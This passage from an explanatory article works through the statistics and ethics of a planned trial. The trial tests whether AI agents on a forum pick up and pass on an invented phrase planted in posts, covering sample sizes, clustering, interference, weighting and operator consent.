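The advantage grows as effects get weaker. When the base rate is zero, p is half of d and the formula reduces to roughly 8/d, so halving the effect doubles the number of agents needed. For the familiar motif, halving the effect nearly quadruples it. The 8 is roughly the number of agents in the exposed group that researchers should expect to use the phrase. If they expect eight there and none in the other group, they will see six or more about 80% of the time, and six against none is the smallest result that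 is significant under an exact test.

These figures assume independent agents. Agents in the same community, like agents that share an operator, provide less evidence than their number suggests. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard correction, which multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

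where m is the number of agents in each community and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how much more alike agents in one community are than agents in different ones. With 20 agents per community and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

| Motif | Independent agents per group | Agents per group in communities of 20 | Communities per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 20% to 25% | 1,116 | 2,176 | 109 |
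| Invented, 0 to 3% | 263 | 513 | 26 |

The correlation of 0.05 is a guess and may be too low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to such trials, reports that most correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20 the multiplier is 4.8, and the invented phrase needs about 1,260 agents per group. Contagion would also raise the correlation, because agents that copy one another become more alike. Adding communities helps more than enlarging them. With five agents from each community and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier falls to 1.2 and 316 agents per group are enough, but they must come from 64 communities.

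### When control agents read the phrase

In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that one participant's outcome doesn't depend on how the others were treated. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it is unavoidable on a forum. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) found that 27.9% of the agents active in Moltbook's first 12 days had posted or commented in more than one community. An agent from a lantern community may visit a heron community, read an adopter's post and use the phrase.

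Suppose that 27.9% of the lantern agents read as much of the heron phrase as the heron agents do. About 0.84% of the lantern agents will then use it, and the difference between the groups will shrink from 3 percentage points to 2.16. This leak will make contagion look weaker than it is and raise the number of independent agents needed per group from 263 to about 640.

Dropping every lantern agent whose reading logs show the heron phrase would leave mostly agents that read little, and these may differ in other ways. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each community gets the planted motif, and that 800 agents read one community each while 400 read three. The chance of never meeting the motif is 1 in 2 for an agent that reads one community and 1 in 8 for an agent that reads three. On average, 400 of the first group and 50 of the second never meet it.

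Now suppose the motif is a familiar one that does not spread through reading, and that 5% of the single-community agents and 20% of the others use it anyway. Then 90 of the 750 exposed agents (12%) use it, compared with 30 of the 450 unexposed agents (6.7%). Exposure appears to raise use by more than five percentage points, even though there is no contagion.

Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, correct for this by weighting each agent by the inverse of its probability of ending up in its condition, which the researchers know because they designed the coin flips. The weighting goes back to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. In the example, each unexposed single-community agent counts for two agents and each unexposed three-community agent for eight:

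(20 × 2 + 10 × 8) / 1,200 = 10%

The exposed agents also come to 10%, so the false effect disappears. An invented phrase can't produce this kind of false effect, because no agent uses it without reading it, but the weights still matter for estimating the size of the real effect.

For more complicated assignments, Aronow and Samii suggest simulating the random draw many times and counting how often each agent lands in each condition. Their method also requires researchers to choose an exposure mapping, a rule that turns the assignment into what each agent received. If they treat one planted post and ten as the same exposure when agents respond to them differently, the estimate can be wrong.

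Weighting works poorly for agents that read many communities. An agent that reads ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of avoiding the motif, so one that did would count as 1,024 agents. *Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (2026) shows that, if the assignment ignores the network, no unbiased estimator avoids this problem, which grows exponentially with the number of communities an agent reads. *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) proposes dividing the network into clusters of closely connected members and assigning each cluster as a whole. If all ten communities are in one cluster, the agent's chance of avoiding the motif is 1 in 2 again. But this requires bigger clusters. With 100 agents in each and the same correlation of 0.05, the multiplier rises from 1.95 to 5.95, and testing the invented phrase takes about 1,565 agents per group.

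#### Measuring the second hop

The trial withholds the planted posts from some members of each community, which makes it a two-stage design. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran developed this method for vaccine trials in *Toward Causal Inference with Interference* (2008). Aronow and Samii analyzed a school experiment with the same design. Researchers first chose schools at random to host an anti-conflict program, then chose students within those schools to take part. The other students in those schools could show whether the program's effects spread. On the forum, the agents that never receive a planted post could show whether the phrase spreads.

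Researchers can't randomly choose which agents adopt the phrase. They can only show some agents the planted posts, and those agents may not adopt it. Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016), in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*, address this problem in people with a peer-encouragement design, in which the researcher randomly nudges a person's contacts towards some behavior and then measures the person. Their experiment found that people who received more feedback gave more feedback to others and kept posting. Estimates from ordinary records, without random nudges, were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

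Suppose that, among agents without planted posts in the heron communities, 40% read at least one adopter's post and 1.2% use the phrase. In the lantern communities, both figures are zero. Reading adopters' posts then raised use of the phrase by 1.2 / 0.4, or 3 percentage points, among the agents that read them. This calculation is valid only if the planted posts affect the other agents solely through what adopters write, which researchers can check in the logs.

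By Lehr's rule, detecting a difference of 1.2 points takes about 660 independent agents without planted posts in each group, or nearly 1,300 if the agents are in communities of 20. Tracing takes fewer. If 263 independent agents each have a 1.2% chance of using the phrase, there is a 96% chance that at least one will, and its log will show whose post it had read. One traced agent is enough to show that a second hop can happen, as long as its operator had nothing to do with it, but measuring how often it happens takes the larger sample.

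### Limits, and whose permission it takes

A successful trial would show that agents on this forum pick up wording from what they read, and perhaps that they pass it on. It would not show that Crustafarianism or talk of consciousness spread that way earlier in the year, because both had other possible sources, and the feed and the models have changed since.

A failed trial would be less informative than a successful one, since agents may ignore nonsense but copy a good joke. If none of 513 agents in communities of 20 used the phrase, the true adoption rate could still be just over 1%, because similarity within communities would make the sample equivalent to about 263 independent agents. At that rate, a phrase could sustain itself if each carrier reached about 90 new readers.

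Agents can also repeat a phrase without believing it or acting on it. Larson, Lewis and Rodríguez (2018), in *From Chatter to Action*, planted useful information in rural Uganda and found that the information spread by simple contagion but acting on it did not. Airoldi and Christakis (2024), in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, found that knowledge spread more readily than behavior in isolated villages. Researchers running the forum trial could attach a harmless practice to the phrase, such as ending a post with its word count, and count separately the agents that mention the practice and those that follow it.

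The trial also needs consent from the operators whose agents it logs and permission from the site. The researchers should tell operators that a harmless invented phrase will appear and what the log records, but should not reveal the phrase until the trial ends, because some operators would mention it to their agents. Operators should keep the consent notice out of their agents' files, because every enrolled agent would then share an instruction that might change how it reads the forum. The researchers can lodge a sealed copy of both phrases with a third party before the trial to prove they chose them in advance while keeping them off the web.

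The logs should contain as little of the operator's private correspondence as possible. The planted posts should never ask readers to repeat the phrase, save it or install anything, because that would test obedience instead of ordinary copying. Agents outside the trial will also read the phrase, and no one will have asked their operators, which is the main reason the site's permission matters. Deleting the planted posts won't remove the phrase from agents' notes, so the researchers should tell operators how to find and delete it. Once they publish the results, later models may learn both phrases in training, so the next trial will have to draw new ones.
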